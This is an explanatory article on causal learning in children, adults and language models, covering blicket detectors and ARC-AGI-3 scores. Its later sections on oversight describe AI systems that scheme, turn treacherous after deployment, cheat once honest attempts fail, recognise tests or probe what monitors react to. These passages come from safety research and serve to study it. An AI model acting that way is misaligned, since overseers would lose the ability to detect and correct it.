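Under a disjunctive rule, one blicket is enough to turn the box on. D and E both failed alone, so neither is a blicket, and F must be the one that turned on the light. Under a conjunctive rule, the box needs two blickets at once. No object could have worked alone, so D's three failures don't show whether it is a blicket, but its success with F means that both are. E may or may not be a blicket, because nobody has tried it with another object.

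| | Is D a blicket? | Is E? | Is F? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunctive: one blicket is enough | No | No | Yes |
| Conjunctive: two blickets are needed | Yes | Unknown | Yes |

The learner's prior decides between the two. Suppose each object has an even chance of being a blicket. Three objects then allow eight combinations of blickets and non-blickets under each rule. The evidence leaves one of these under the disjunctive rule (only F) and two under the conjunctive rule (D and F, with or without E). Bayes' rule gives

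P(conjunctive | evidence) / P(disjunctive | evidence) = 2 × P(conjunctive) / P(disjunctive).

A learner who starts by thinking the two rules are equally likely should now give the conjunctive rule a probability of two thirds. A learner who starts by giving it 5 percent should move only to about 10 percent, and will still believe that D is not a blicket. Psychologists call such a starting belief an overhypothesis, because it concerns which kinds of hypothesis are likely.

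Anyone allowed to experiment can find out whether the rule is disjunctive or conjunctive by putting F on the box by itself. The box will light up only if the rule is disjunctive.

### Children, adults and the less usual rule

In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014) showed this evidence to 32 four-year-olds and 138 university students. Each participant had first watched the same box respond to three other objects. In the disjunctive group, single objects turned the box on, and in the conjunctive group, only a particular pair did. After the conjunctive examples, children called D a blicket 66 percent of the time, while adults did so only 24 percent of the time. After the disjunctive examples, both children and adults usually said that D was not a blicket.

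Adults might have understood the rule but hesitated to call an object a "blicket" if it does nothing by itself. In a second experiment, the researchers also asked new participants which objects they would use to turn the box on. After conjunctive examples, 21 of 25 children chose more than one object, while 18 of 28 adults chose just one, which would not have worked on that box. The researchers also changed the evidence so that the box lit up half the time when D was on it and half the time when E was. Children still called D a blicket more often than E (92 percent versus 68 percent), so they were not just going by how often each object appeared with the light.

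The children did not simply favour the conjunctive rule. Another 24 children, who saw no earlier examples, called D a blicket only 42 percent of the time, not significantly more than after disjunctive examples. Lucas and colleagues think children may prefer the disjunctive rule too, but give it up more easily because they have less experience to support it.

Adults do better when they can run their own tests. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave 306 adults an online version with four objects, two of which worked the machine. A third chose their own tests, a third watched someone else's, and the rest proposed tests but saw the results of a different person's tests. Under the conjunctive rule, 69 percent of those who ran their own tests identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45 percent of those who watched and 12 percent of those who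 only proposed tests. Planning a test evidently helped little when people didn't see its result, although the mismatched results may also have confused them.

### Language models with the detector

The first language models tested on the task were weak at it. Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, described the detector in text to GPT-3 and PaLM. When the description included examples of both kinds of box, the models nearly always picked the right rule for a new box. But GPT-3 often named too many blickets, including objects that belonged to other boxes. The researchers also trained agents by trial and error for up to three million steps. The agents mastered the arrangements they had practised on but failed on those held back from training.

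Google's LaMDA did no better. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) reports that causal reasoning was LaMDA's weakest area and suggests that causal learning may require exploring the real world, which text cannot replace.

In a larger study, *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned the detector into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. At each step the model put one object on the machine or took one off, and was told whether the light was on. After at most 32 steps, it had to name the blickets. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, did worse with eight objects and worse still under the conjunctive rule. A simple program that always took the most informative next step solved every case, in a similar number of steps under either rule. Some of the language models explored less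 efficiently than an agent that acted at random.

Poor exploration explained only part of the models' errors. When the researchers gave the models the program's own record of tests, which left only one possible answer, every model improved, but only R1 came close to a perfect score.

Samiei and colleagues gave six newer models the same task as the adults who ran their own tests. Most of the models still did worse than people on the conjunctive rule, but OpenAI's GPT-5 did better.

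| | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92 | 100 |
| Adults | 67 | 94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 63 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 79 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 33 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 75 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 4 | 46 |

*Percentage of attempts that identified both the objects and the rule, calculated from the counts that Samiei and colleagues report. Each model had 24 attempts at each rule, and 51 adults tried each rule once.*

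The paper describes even the strong models as generally below top human performance on the conjunctive rule, but its "top" humans are people selected for getting the answer right. GPT-5 did better than the average adult. It also worked about as efficiently. Four objects and two rules make 32 hypotheses, and the information from a test is

information gained = log₂(hypotheses left before the test / hypotheses left after it).

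An ideal experimenter would need about five tests to narrow 32 hypotheses to one, because doing so takes five bits and a yes-or-no result provides at most one bit on average. Under the conjunctive rule, adults who succeeded averaged 11.2 tests and GPT-5 averaged 10.4. The suggestion that text cannot teach this kind of learning has not held up, at least when the detector is described in text.

### Do the models share adults' biases?

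Every model in the table did worse on the conjunctive rule, as the adults did. The conjunctive version may be harder for anyone, so this gap does not establish a shared bias. GX-Chen's program needed about the same number of steps for both rules, but Samiei and colleagues argue that a conjunctive rule takes more tests to establish.

GX-Chen and colleagues have better evidence, because they also gave models the ambiguous evidence from the experiments with children and adults. After seeing examples of a conjunctive box, most models still tended to answer as if one blicket were enough, as adults do but four-year-olds do not. The models also explored less when the rule was disjunctive, but children don't seem to. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children took an average of 12.45 actions with a conjunctive detector and 12.39 with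 a disjunctive one.

If the problem is a lopsided prior, flattening the prior should fix it. GX-Chen and colleagues had a model list many hypotheses, treated them all as equally likely, and told the model to choose actions that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses on the list, the model did as well on the conjunctive rule as on the disjunctive one. This is good evidence that the model could reason about conjunctive causes but had not been considering them enough. GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that models pick up the preference for disjunctive rules from text written by adults, but they did not test this.

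Models also resemble adults in how they look for evidence. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and let them test other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 gets a yes and learns little. Trying 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake, because it also gets a yes but doesn't fit the guess. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with eleven language models, counting some twice because they could run with or without step-by-step reasoning. All eleven proposed triples that fitted their current guess more often than triples that didn't.

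With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33 to 41 percent, but the model also ran seven confirming tests for every disconfirming one, up from two. Instructions to consider opposites or alternatives helped more, raising average success from 42 to 56 percent among models that reasoned before answering. Models trained to follow such strategies without being told also did better on the blicket task. A confirming test can expose an error when the true rule is narrower than the guess, but the hidden rules in this study were mostly broad.

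Whether a model's causal priors resemble those of adults depends on the bias being tested. Suppose a lawn is wet, and either rain or a sprinkler could have caused it. Learning that the sprinkler was on should make rain less likely, an inference known as explaining away, but people typically adjust too little. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compared more than 20 models with people on 11 such problems and found that most models did not share this weakness. The models kept more strictly to the stated causes, while people seemed to allow for unstated ones.

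Allowing for unmentioned causes is useful when a situation contains some. *CausalGame* (2026) tests agents in games with hidden mechanisms. In one game, the agent sees only the drones that survive, so it can easily misjudge what makes a drone survive. None of the agents tested showed reliable causal thinking, though some got good ratings by luck.

### When the evidence is unreliable

A blicket detector always responds in the same way, but in everyday life a key can stick in the right lock. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, reanalysed an earlier experiment in which even the right key sometimes failed. One hundred children aged seven to ten had five minutes to open five boxes with 13 keys. Each box was marked with several copies of a shape, and it opened with the key whose number matched the number of shapes. A teacher in a video had told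 the children to match colours instead, which worked only for the red box.

Of the 100 children, 66 percent opened all five boxes, but only 15 percent then applied the number rule to new boxes. Most of the children who opened all five had done so without learning how the boxes worked.

Children often tried the same key in the same box again straight after it failed. This can be sensible if they think the keys are unreliable. Qin and colleagues represent how reliable children think the keys are by a number ρ between 0 and 1. If a rule predicts that a key will work, the key should open the box with probability ρ and fail with probability 1 − ρ. Each failure therefore multiplies the weight of that rule by 1 − ρ, while a rule that predicted the failure keeps its full weight. One failure eliminates a rule if ρ is 1, but if ρ is 0.8, the rule keeps a fifth of its weight after one failure and a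 twenty-fifth after two. A mathematical model fitted the children's behaviour best when it included this uncertainty and could also invent new rules during the task.

The language models in the study did less of the task than the children. They proposed rules as short computer programs, while a separate algorithm weighed the evidence and chose which key to try. In an example run with unreliable keys, GPT-5.2 found the number rule by the 14th attempt. DeepSeek V3.2 never found it, even with reliable keys and a full description of the boxes. Models that failed to find the rule could still open all the boxes by combining separate explanations, and Qin and colleagues explain many of the children's results the same way.

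The models and children differed in other ways. The models always began by matching colours, as instructed, while 21 of the children tried something else first. When the models had to inspect the boxes to count the shapes, they tried a few keys and then inspected systematically. The children varied much more, and 30 of them never picked up a box. The models also proposed mostly simple rules based on obvious features such as colour, shape and number. This made them efficient because the true rule was one of these, but a less obvious rule might have favoured the children.

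The comparison between children and models is indirect, because the children handled real boxes and keys while the models had text descriptions and help from an algorithm. The original experiment may also have been in the models' training data. The results are better evidence of which explanations each group considered than of which group learns better.

### Games without instructions

In all these experiments, the learner at least knows the aim. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation, provides neither the rules nor the aim. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts.

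*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the design, states that the games assume only the core knowledge that some psychologists attribute to infants. Players need to know that objects persist and can collide, fall or bounce, that shapes can rotate or enclose one another, and that some objects pursue goals. The designers left out numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make the games unlike existing ones, and they required that random play almost never complete a level after the first.

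ARC Prize describes its ARC-AGI-3 games as 100 percent solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people completed each one the first time they played it. Most games had around ten testers, all members of the public. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145, or 42 percent, were successful. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest.

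### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 measures action efficiency, because a player who blindly tries everything may win without understanding much. For each level, the score is

level score = (h / a)²,

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI system used. A system that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25 percent, and one that needs 100 gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third.

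Scores were first measured against the second-best human player on each level. In April 2026, ARC Prize switched to the median player, because on at least one level the number of actions needed could depend on a lucky early choice. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 percent, so that one slow level would no longer keep an otherwise fast player below 100 percent overall. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point, far too little to account for the rise in scores later in the year.

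The median covers only people who completed the level, so on later levels the baseline describes the more successful players. On the other hand, ARC Prize paid people a bonus for each game they finished, not for using fewer actions, so people who could click quickly had little reason to think hard before every click.

### From random clicking to fewer actions than people

The strongest early systems learned almost purely by trial and error. In the summer of 2025, ARC Prize ran a competition on preview versions of the games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that the winner was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen. It completed 18 levels in about 256,000 actions, or roughly 14,000 per level. At the start of one game, it clicked nearly 350 times without result before it learned what it could click on.

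General-purpose models did even worse. In March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 percent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20 percent and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10 percent. A system that completed only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as people do, would have scored nearly 7 percent.

The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent, but people could study their recorded reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on 160 replays. Other AI models helped find the errors, and people checked the findings by hand. The most common problem was that a model identified an action's effect but not its purpose. For example, Opus 4.7 identified that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but never combined the two to reproduce the target picture.

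Both models also mistook new games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. In one game, the player had to find the right combination of keys, but GPT-5.5 treated it as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and wasted actions on moves that made sense only in Breakout. This is a more extreme form of the adults' problem with the blicket detector, since expectations from earlier experience outweighed the evidence. It also undermines the assumption that a game designed around core knowledge will test only core knowledge, because players also use other things they have learned.

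Success could be as misleading as failure. In another game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions despite mistakenly believing that a click teleported its character. On the second level, where the player had to push objects and match shapes, the model kept this theory and never recovered. Someone who saw only the first level's score would have assumed that the model understood the game, just as someone who saw a child open all five boxes in the key experiment would have assumed that the child understood the task.

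Opus 4.7 stuck to wrong theories, while GPT-5.5 often found the right idea and then moved on to others. ARC Prize could see this difference only by reading the models' reasoning. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize had to run it again in a special mode that drew out fuller explanations.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly solved the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two main set-ups. In the standard one, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes, which people can read. In the other, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning state between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

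| Reasoning effort | Visible notes only | Hidden state preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

*Score in percent on the semi-private games, as reported by ARC Prize.*

GPT-6 Astra, run at maximum effort with its hidden state preserved, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected that AI systems, even after they began to win, would still need more exploration than people.

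Hidden reasoning may explain only part of the jump from 62.7 to 99.9 percent, because the second set-up also changes how the model remembers a long game. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", the score rose from 35.2 to 96.7 percent, which suggests that much of the gain came from keeping track of earlier work rather than from thinking longer. Earlier results also suggest that the surrounding software matters. On a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored zero by itself and 97.1 percent with software that researchers had built to manage its history, though the same software did not improve its score on another game.

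GPT-6 Astra's notes were also unusually compact. The model invented a shorthand for each game that recorded where objects were and the sequence of moves to make. In a third set-up, where it could write and run code, it built a small set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. Another program checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. Files like these, if saved, are a good record of how a system's theory developed.

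### What a low action count means

ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves that affect the game as actions, not reasoning steps or calls to other tools. A model can therefore consider and reject a wrong theory, or have a program search through thousands of possible moves, without using any actions. Action efficiency measures how much visible trial and error a system needs, which may be much less than the total. Two separate questions are how much models can work out in reasoning that nobody can read, and what a loss of visible errors would mean for oversight.

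GPT-6 Astra had no instructions, so however good its priors were, it still had to press keys to find out what they did. ARC Prize distinguishes in principle between exploratory actions, which reveal the rules, and actions that carry out a plan, but its figures for GPT-6 Astra combine the two. The model may have used fewer actions than people because it ran fewer experiments, or because it took a shorter route once it knew the rules. Only fewer experiments would show that it learned from less experience. Half as many actions also doesn't mean half as many mistakes, because exploratory actions aren't necessarily errors.

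The games also make fast learning easier than it would be in many real situations. They are deterministic, so a key that rotates an object once will do so again under the same conditions, and a single press can be enough to learn what it does. The children with the unreliable keys could not rely on a single try in this way. Each game has a definite way to win, and the player has unlimited time to think because nothing moves between turns. ARC Prize says that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

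Training on similar games could also explain the high scores. ARC Prize believes that leading models had already trained on many tasks like those in its two earlier benchmarks. In one case, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's code for colours in its reasoning although the prompt did not include it. To reduce this problem in ARC-AGI-3, the designers kept 110 of the 135 games private and gave them mechanics that overlap little with those of the public games. GPT-6 Astra is therefore unlikely to have memorised solutions, but practice on many different invented games could still have taught it how such games tend to work.

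That would also be a prior, though not necessarily a human-like one. Expecting small grid puzzles to have a few consistent mechanics, which later levels combine, would save many actions in ARC-AGI-3 but few in a kitchen. We cannot tell from the scores whether a model benefited from such an expectation or from core knowledge, better reasoning or better memory. The large effect of the set-up suggests that memory mattered a great deal, since the same model, with the same training, consistently matched people only when its earlier work was preserved.

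## The argument that fewer visible errors weaken oversight

GPT-6 Astra solved nearly every ARC-AGI-3 level in fewer actions than people needed, at least when it could keep its earlier work. A system like that leaves fewer failed attempts behind, and overseers rely partly on failed attempts when they decide whether a system is safe to release. Good priors may therefore have a cost. The argument goes as follows:

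1. A system with better priors makes fewer errors on tasks that are new to it.
2. The errors a system makes while learning show overseers how it fails.
3. No other source of evidence fully replaces those errors.
4. Overseers of a system with better priors therefore know less, before release, about how it will fail.

Nobody seems to have tested this argument as a whole. Most of the relevant writing is about the broader question of whether developers can make very capable AI systems safe without first seeing them fail badly. That writing concerns general capability, not infant-like expectations about objects and causes, and its conclusions don't always apply here.

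### What overseers learn from errors

A prior reduces errors only where it is accurate. An inaccurate one adds errors, as when GPT-5.5 mistook a new game for Breakout, but overseers can at least see mistakes like this. A prior that is accurate in testing but not in use is more worrying. For example, a system tested only on the ARC-AGI-3 games could safely assume that a key that failed once would fail again. If it later faced unreliable keys, like those in the children's experiment, it would then discard the right key, and overseers would see no errors from this assumption until after release.

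Overseers can learn a lot from the errors that do occur. Suppose a warehouse robot drops thirty boxes in testing, and all of them are heavier at one end. Its overseers learn that it ignores how weight is distributed, and they can keep it away from such loads until it improves. Failed attempts also show what a system is willing to try. An agent that cannot open a file might ask for access, look for another copy or try to guess the password. If it understands the computer well enough to find another copy straight away, the log records only that action, and its overseers don't learn whether it would have tried to guess the password.

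However, an error helps oversight only if someone notices it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people check the work of AI agents. With the usual long display of steps and summaries, people missed small errors that had large effects. A redesigned display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Overseers would therefore have learned nothing from some of the errors that better priors remove, because they would not have noticed them.

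### Do early errors resemble dangerous ones?

Overseers study minor errors partly to prevent catastrophic ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that this will work well enough. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that developers must get alignment, or making an AI's goals match what people intend, right on the "first critical try". This is the point when an AI first becomes capable enough that a failure would kill everyone. Developers can learn from weaker systems before then, but nobody would be alive to learn from that failure. Yudkowsky also expects some problems to appear only when a system is capable enough to have new options, or to return after an early fix seemed to work.

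Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky often conflates two claims. Christiano agrees that developers have to succeed on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. They also disagree about producing dangerous problems early to study them. Yudkowsky thinks this helps only if researchers can foresee the problems, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still work on the real problems. Christiano answers that researchers can study deceptive behaviour in advance, and that solving it would let them study the problems it might otherwise hide.

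Needing to succeed the first time is not always alarming. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the simple example of a sip from a new bottle of water. It is a critical try because the drinker could not learn from a fatal poisoning, but poison is very unlikely. The moon landing was harder, and its engineers succeeded because they had learned enough from lower-stakes work. The level of concern should therefore depend on how likely failure is and how much developers can learn from safer situations.

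If Yudkowsky is right that early errors reveal little about dangerous ones, overseers lose little when better priors remove those early errors. They lose more if Christiano is right, but in that case they can also learn more from other experiments.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe would need skills that extend far beyond its training, because it would have to do things it could not practise through a million failed runs. Christiano instead expects early powerful systems to train on smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine these abilities in large projects. This training would still produce many errors, although people might not look at most of them.

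### Three kinds of failure

How much overseers lose also depends on which failures disappear. A system may lack skill, as when a robot misjudges the edge of a table and drops a cup. It may be skilful but have a goal that generalizes wrongly, producing the intended behaviour in training but not elsewhere. Or it may deliberately act against what it knows its overseers want. The computer scientist Benjamin Plaut similarly distinguishes "trying to be safe and failing" from "not trying to be safe" in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*.

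Better physical and causal priors directly reduce failures of skill, but they may do nothing about a wrong goal. Plaut describes an experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent jumps over walls and gaps and avoids enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent eventually collected it about 95 percent of the time. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still jumped gaps and avoided enemies, but it ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand wall, because that was the goal it had learned.

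The agent presumably fell into many gaps while it was learning, but those falls could not have revealed the wrong goal, because the coin and the wall were in the same place on every training level. If the agent had already understood gaps and enemies, it would have failed less often in training, and its overseers would have known just as much about its goal. Once the coin had moved, they might even have learned more from the skilful agent, because an agent that falls into the first gap gives little sign of where it was heading. After release, though, the same skill would make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

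Plaut's example of a coffee-making robot shows why physical knowledge cannot settle what goals a system should have. The robot has trained only on clear worktops and now encounters a vase in the way. Nothing in its training indicates whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. Accurate physical priors would let the robot predict that the vase will fall if pushed over the edge, but not whether anyone would mind it breaking.

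Better priors may make deliberate misconduct harder to catch. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a possible "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well in training but turns on people after seeing compelling evidence that it is in deployment. Physical priors, such as knowing how boxes fall, would hardly help it do this, but causal priors might, because a system that needs few attempts to work out what its monitors react to gives them fewer chances to catch it. Carlsmith's essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) mentions incompetence as one reason overseers might catch a scheming AI, meaning one that misleads them as part of a plan to gain power.

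Whether fewer visible errors weaken oversight depends heavily on the mix of failures. Suppose a system fails 50 times in a thousand test tasks for lack of skill, and twice because it has a wrong goal. Better priors reduce the failures of skill to five. Overseers now see seven failures instead of 52, but these still include both that reveal the wrong goal, which may now be easier to find.

The argument about priors is most convincing if the wrong goal shows only when the system is struggling. For example, some agents might cheat only after their honest attempts fail. Better priors would let such an agent succeed honestly on every test, so its overseers would not discover that it cheats until it met a harder task, perhaps after release.

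To find out how common such cases are, researchers could train two versions of an agent that differ mainly in their prior knowledge of objects and causes, and give each version's test records to a separate group of overseers. Each group would then predict how its agent will fail on new tasks. If the group assigned the agent with more prior knowledge missed more of its serious failures, that would support the whole argument. The researchers would need to count failures of skill separately from other failures, since that agent would have fewer skill failures to predict.

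### Do skills generalize further than goals?

Yudkowsky also argues that capabilities generalize further than alignment once they begin to generalize far. His reason is that when a system has a wrong belief about the world, its predictions fail and training corrects the belief, but nothing similar corrects a goal that produces the right behaviour in every training case and the wrong behaviour elsewhere. Physical priors fit the part of this argument about beliefs. A box that hangs too far over an edge falls every time, so training can correct a model that predicts otherwise, whereas no CoinRun training level penalized the agent for trying to reach the wall.

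His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people used the intelligence it gave them to invent contraception and go to the moon. Christiano considers this a weak analogy because developers can shape an AI's training deliberately. He thinks animal breeding is a closer analogy. If people were bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction, he thinks they would quite likely turn out that way, at least within the present range of human behaviour.

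The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued for the opposite conclusion, that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities. Knowing what people want is usually easier than knowing how to achieve it. Someone who doesn't know how to engineer a plague can still firmly oppose doing so, and a model could likewise learn to reject the idea long before it could carry it out.

Part of the disagreement is about how independently future systems will learn. If people remain involved at every stage, they can say what they want whenever a new option appears. A system that develops its own ideas, keeps the ones that work and builds on them could reach situations that nobody considered when giving it feedback. Its goals would then have to remain sound without correction as its abilities and options changed.

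Evidence from existing models is mixed. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that people who count strange behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard should also count good behaviour there as evidence that it is easier. He thinks current models' good behaviour carries over fairly well, though not perfectly.

Physical and causal priors are only a small part of the capabilities in this debate. A better sense of when one object will support another would give a household robot few new options. Better causal priors could give it more, because a robot that quickly works out how unfamiliar equipment responds can do things its overseers never tested.

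### Looking for failures on purpose

Overseers can make a task harder until the system fails, rather than wait for it to make mistakes. FlipTest did this by placing boxes very close to the tipping point. For failures of skill, such tests can replace much of what overseers would have learned from watching the system practise.

Carlsmith is optimistic about how much deliberate testing can reveal. Researchers can run an AI on a vast range of inputs, often quickly and cheaply. When they find bad behaviour, they can vary the situation to isolate its cause, then change the training and observe the effect. Employers can't study job applicants this way. Researchers can also train a model to scheme so that they have a known example to study.

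Carlsmith calls the central problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can safely train and test an AI only on safe inputs, where it has no real opportunity to cause a catastrophe. They then need it to behave well on dangerous inputs, where it has that opportunity, and they may not get another chance if it behaves badly. This problem would exist even if the AI had made thousands of errors while learning.

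He gives an example of how developers might still gain confidence. Suppose they can never test an AI with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team, but want to be sure that when it meets them it will not press a button that would give it more computing power. They could train it not to press the button when it meets other people, then test it with fans of the Jets, Patriots and Bills, whom they had left out of training. If it behaves well with all of them, and is not trying to mislead its developers, it will probably behave well with Dolphins fans. But a real chance to seize power differs from any safe test much more than one group of fans differs from another.

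Developers could try to trick the AI into thinking it has such a chance. Carlsmith thinks they should not count on this, because a sufficiently capable AI may recognise the test. Safe inputs also become scarcer as an AI becomes more capable, since a system very good at hacking may be dangerous to run even for a test. He therefore recommends that developers increase an AI's capabilities only while it has no dangerous options, then test it thoroughly before giving it any. The same precaution would make sense after training that greatly improves a system's priors.

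*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says that nobody can list every sequence of actions open to an agent designed to work without step-by-step instructions. Testing long tasks is also much more expensive than testing single answers, so the paper recommends closer human supervision while agents are working. In some work, people may not be able to tell whether a result is right even after examining it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that do alignment research. If one wrongly concludes that a new model is safe, developers may release the model before anyone finds the mistake. Such systems have to do this research well the first time. One way to prepare them is to train them on tasks that are easier to check and rely on the skill carrying over to alignment research.

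Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes that developers of early systems with human-level general abilities prioritize safeguards that let them catch and correct a misaligned model, even after release, so that they don't have to align it perfectly from the start. These safeguards would be less reliable against a misaligned model that rarely made visible mistakes, so developers would have to test them on models they had deliberately made misaligned.

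So probably nothing fully replaces natural errors, but testers can get most of the same information about a system's skill by setting harder tasks. They have more trouble detecting goals that emerge only in situations they didn't think to create, and the most trouble with a system that recognises their tests.

### Would human-like expectations make a system easier to predict?

If a model shares people's expectations about objects and causes, overseers can use their own intuitions to predict what it will do, and may not need to learn from as many failures. Carlsmith similarly accepts that an AI with strange motives is harder to predict in new situations, but he considers human-likeness only one possible source of confidence. An image classifier, for example, may be reliable enough for ordinary use even though it can be fooled by specially altered pictures that would not fool a person.

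He argues that safe motives need not be human-like either. Suppose an AI has learned what he calls "schmonesty" instead of honesty. It behaves honestly in training and testing, with no intention to deceive its developers, but schmonesty differs from honesty in some other cases. The difference would be catastrophic only if it led to sufficiently dangerous behaviour in situations the AI actually encountered. Even so, he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain AI systems smarter than people, and wants any developers who do so to move away from it quickly.

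Human-like expectations about the physical world do not guarantee good motives. A burglar has the same expectations about doors and windows as most people, which helps a homeowner predict how a burglar might get in but not whether a visitor is a burglar.

Shared expectations can also hide errors. An overseer who assumes that one blicket is enough to turn on the machine will see nothing odd when a model makes the same assumption. Mistakes that people would never make may be easier to notice, though harder to predict.

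### Asking for help instead of failing

Fewer errors also mean less harm. Letting a surgical robot make more mistakes so that its overseers can study them would endanger patients. Plaut notes that most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees essentially try every possible behaviour, which works only if the learner can recover from any error. In his example, a learner chooses between two actions, one leading to a high reward for ever and the other to a low reward for ever. Without other information, it cannot find out which is which until it is too late.

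His alternative is to train systems to recognise unfamiliar situations and then ask for help or do something safe. Plaut and colleagues proved that this can work under certain assumptions. Let regret(T) be the difference between the total reward that a human mentor would expect to earn over T steps and the total that the agent expects to earn, and let requests(T) be the number of times the agent asks for help. For their algorithm,

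regret(T) / T → 0 and requests(T) / T → 0 as T grows.

The agent's average performance therefore approaches the mentor's, while it asks for help less and less often. The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are and that what it learns in one carries over to similar ones. Plaut acknowledges that exact measurement is unrealistic.

An agent that judges similarity by appearance could wrongly expect an overhanging box to stay on the table because a nearly identical one did. Accurate physical priors would lead it to compare the positions of the boxes' centres instead, which could make a cautious agent safer.

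Experiments on caution have had mixed results. Plaut and colleagues tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tool-use tasks. When the instructions stated precisely when to quit, average safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Another language model did the scoring. The researchers did not compare these instructions with a general reminder to be safe, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement. In CoinRun, some sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random, possibly because the change in the coin's position was too subtle for them to detect.

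Requests for help could give overseers some of the information they used to get from errors, ideally before any harm occurs. But strong priors can make a new situation seem familiar. GPT-5.5, for example, would have had little reason to ask for help with a game it mistook for Breakout. A system hiding its aims would also avoid asking. For this reason, Plaut proposes caution as part of alignment training, not as a way to catch misaligned systems after release.

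He also suggests that systems could learn from close calls, such as a car passing within inches of another. Overseers could do the same. If a robot sets a cup down one centimetre from where it would tip, a record of the cup's position will be useful even if the robot rarely breaks a cup.

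## Estimating failure rates when tests show few failures

A robot that has carried 3,000 boxes without dropping one may still drop one box in every thousand. Suppose it drops each box with probability p, whatever happened to the others. The chance that it carries n boxes without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The usual upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

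(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a robot carries 3,000 boxes without dropping one, the rule of three puts the 95 percent upper bound on its drop rate at about 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. If robots of this type then carry ten million boxes, a 0.1 percent rate would mean 10,000 dropped boxes. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the 3,000 trials can't establish that.

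Drug companies have the same problem when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces the rule in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that regulators expect companies to use it. The rule also works for subgroups. If only 300 of the robot's 3,000 boxes were made of glass, the upper bound on the failure rate for glass boxes is 1 percent.

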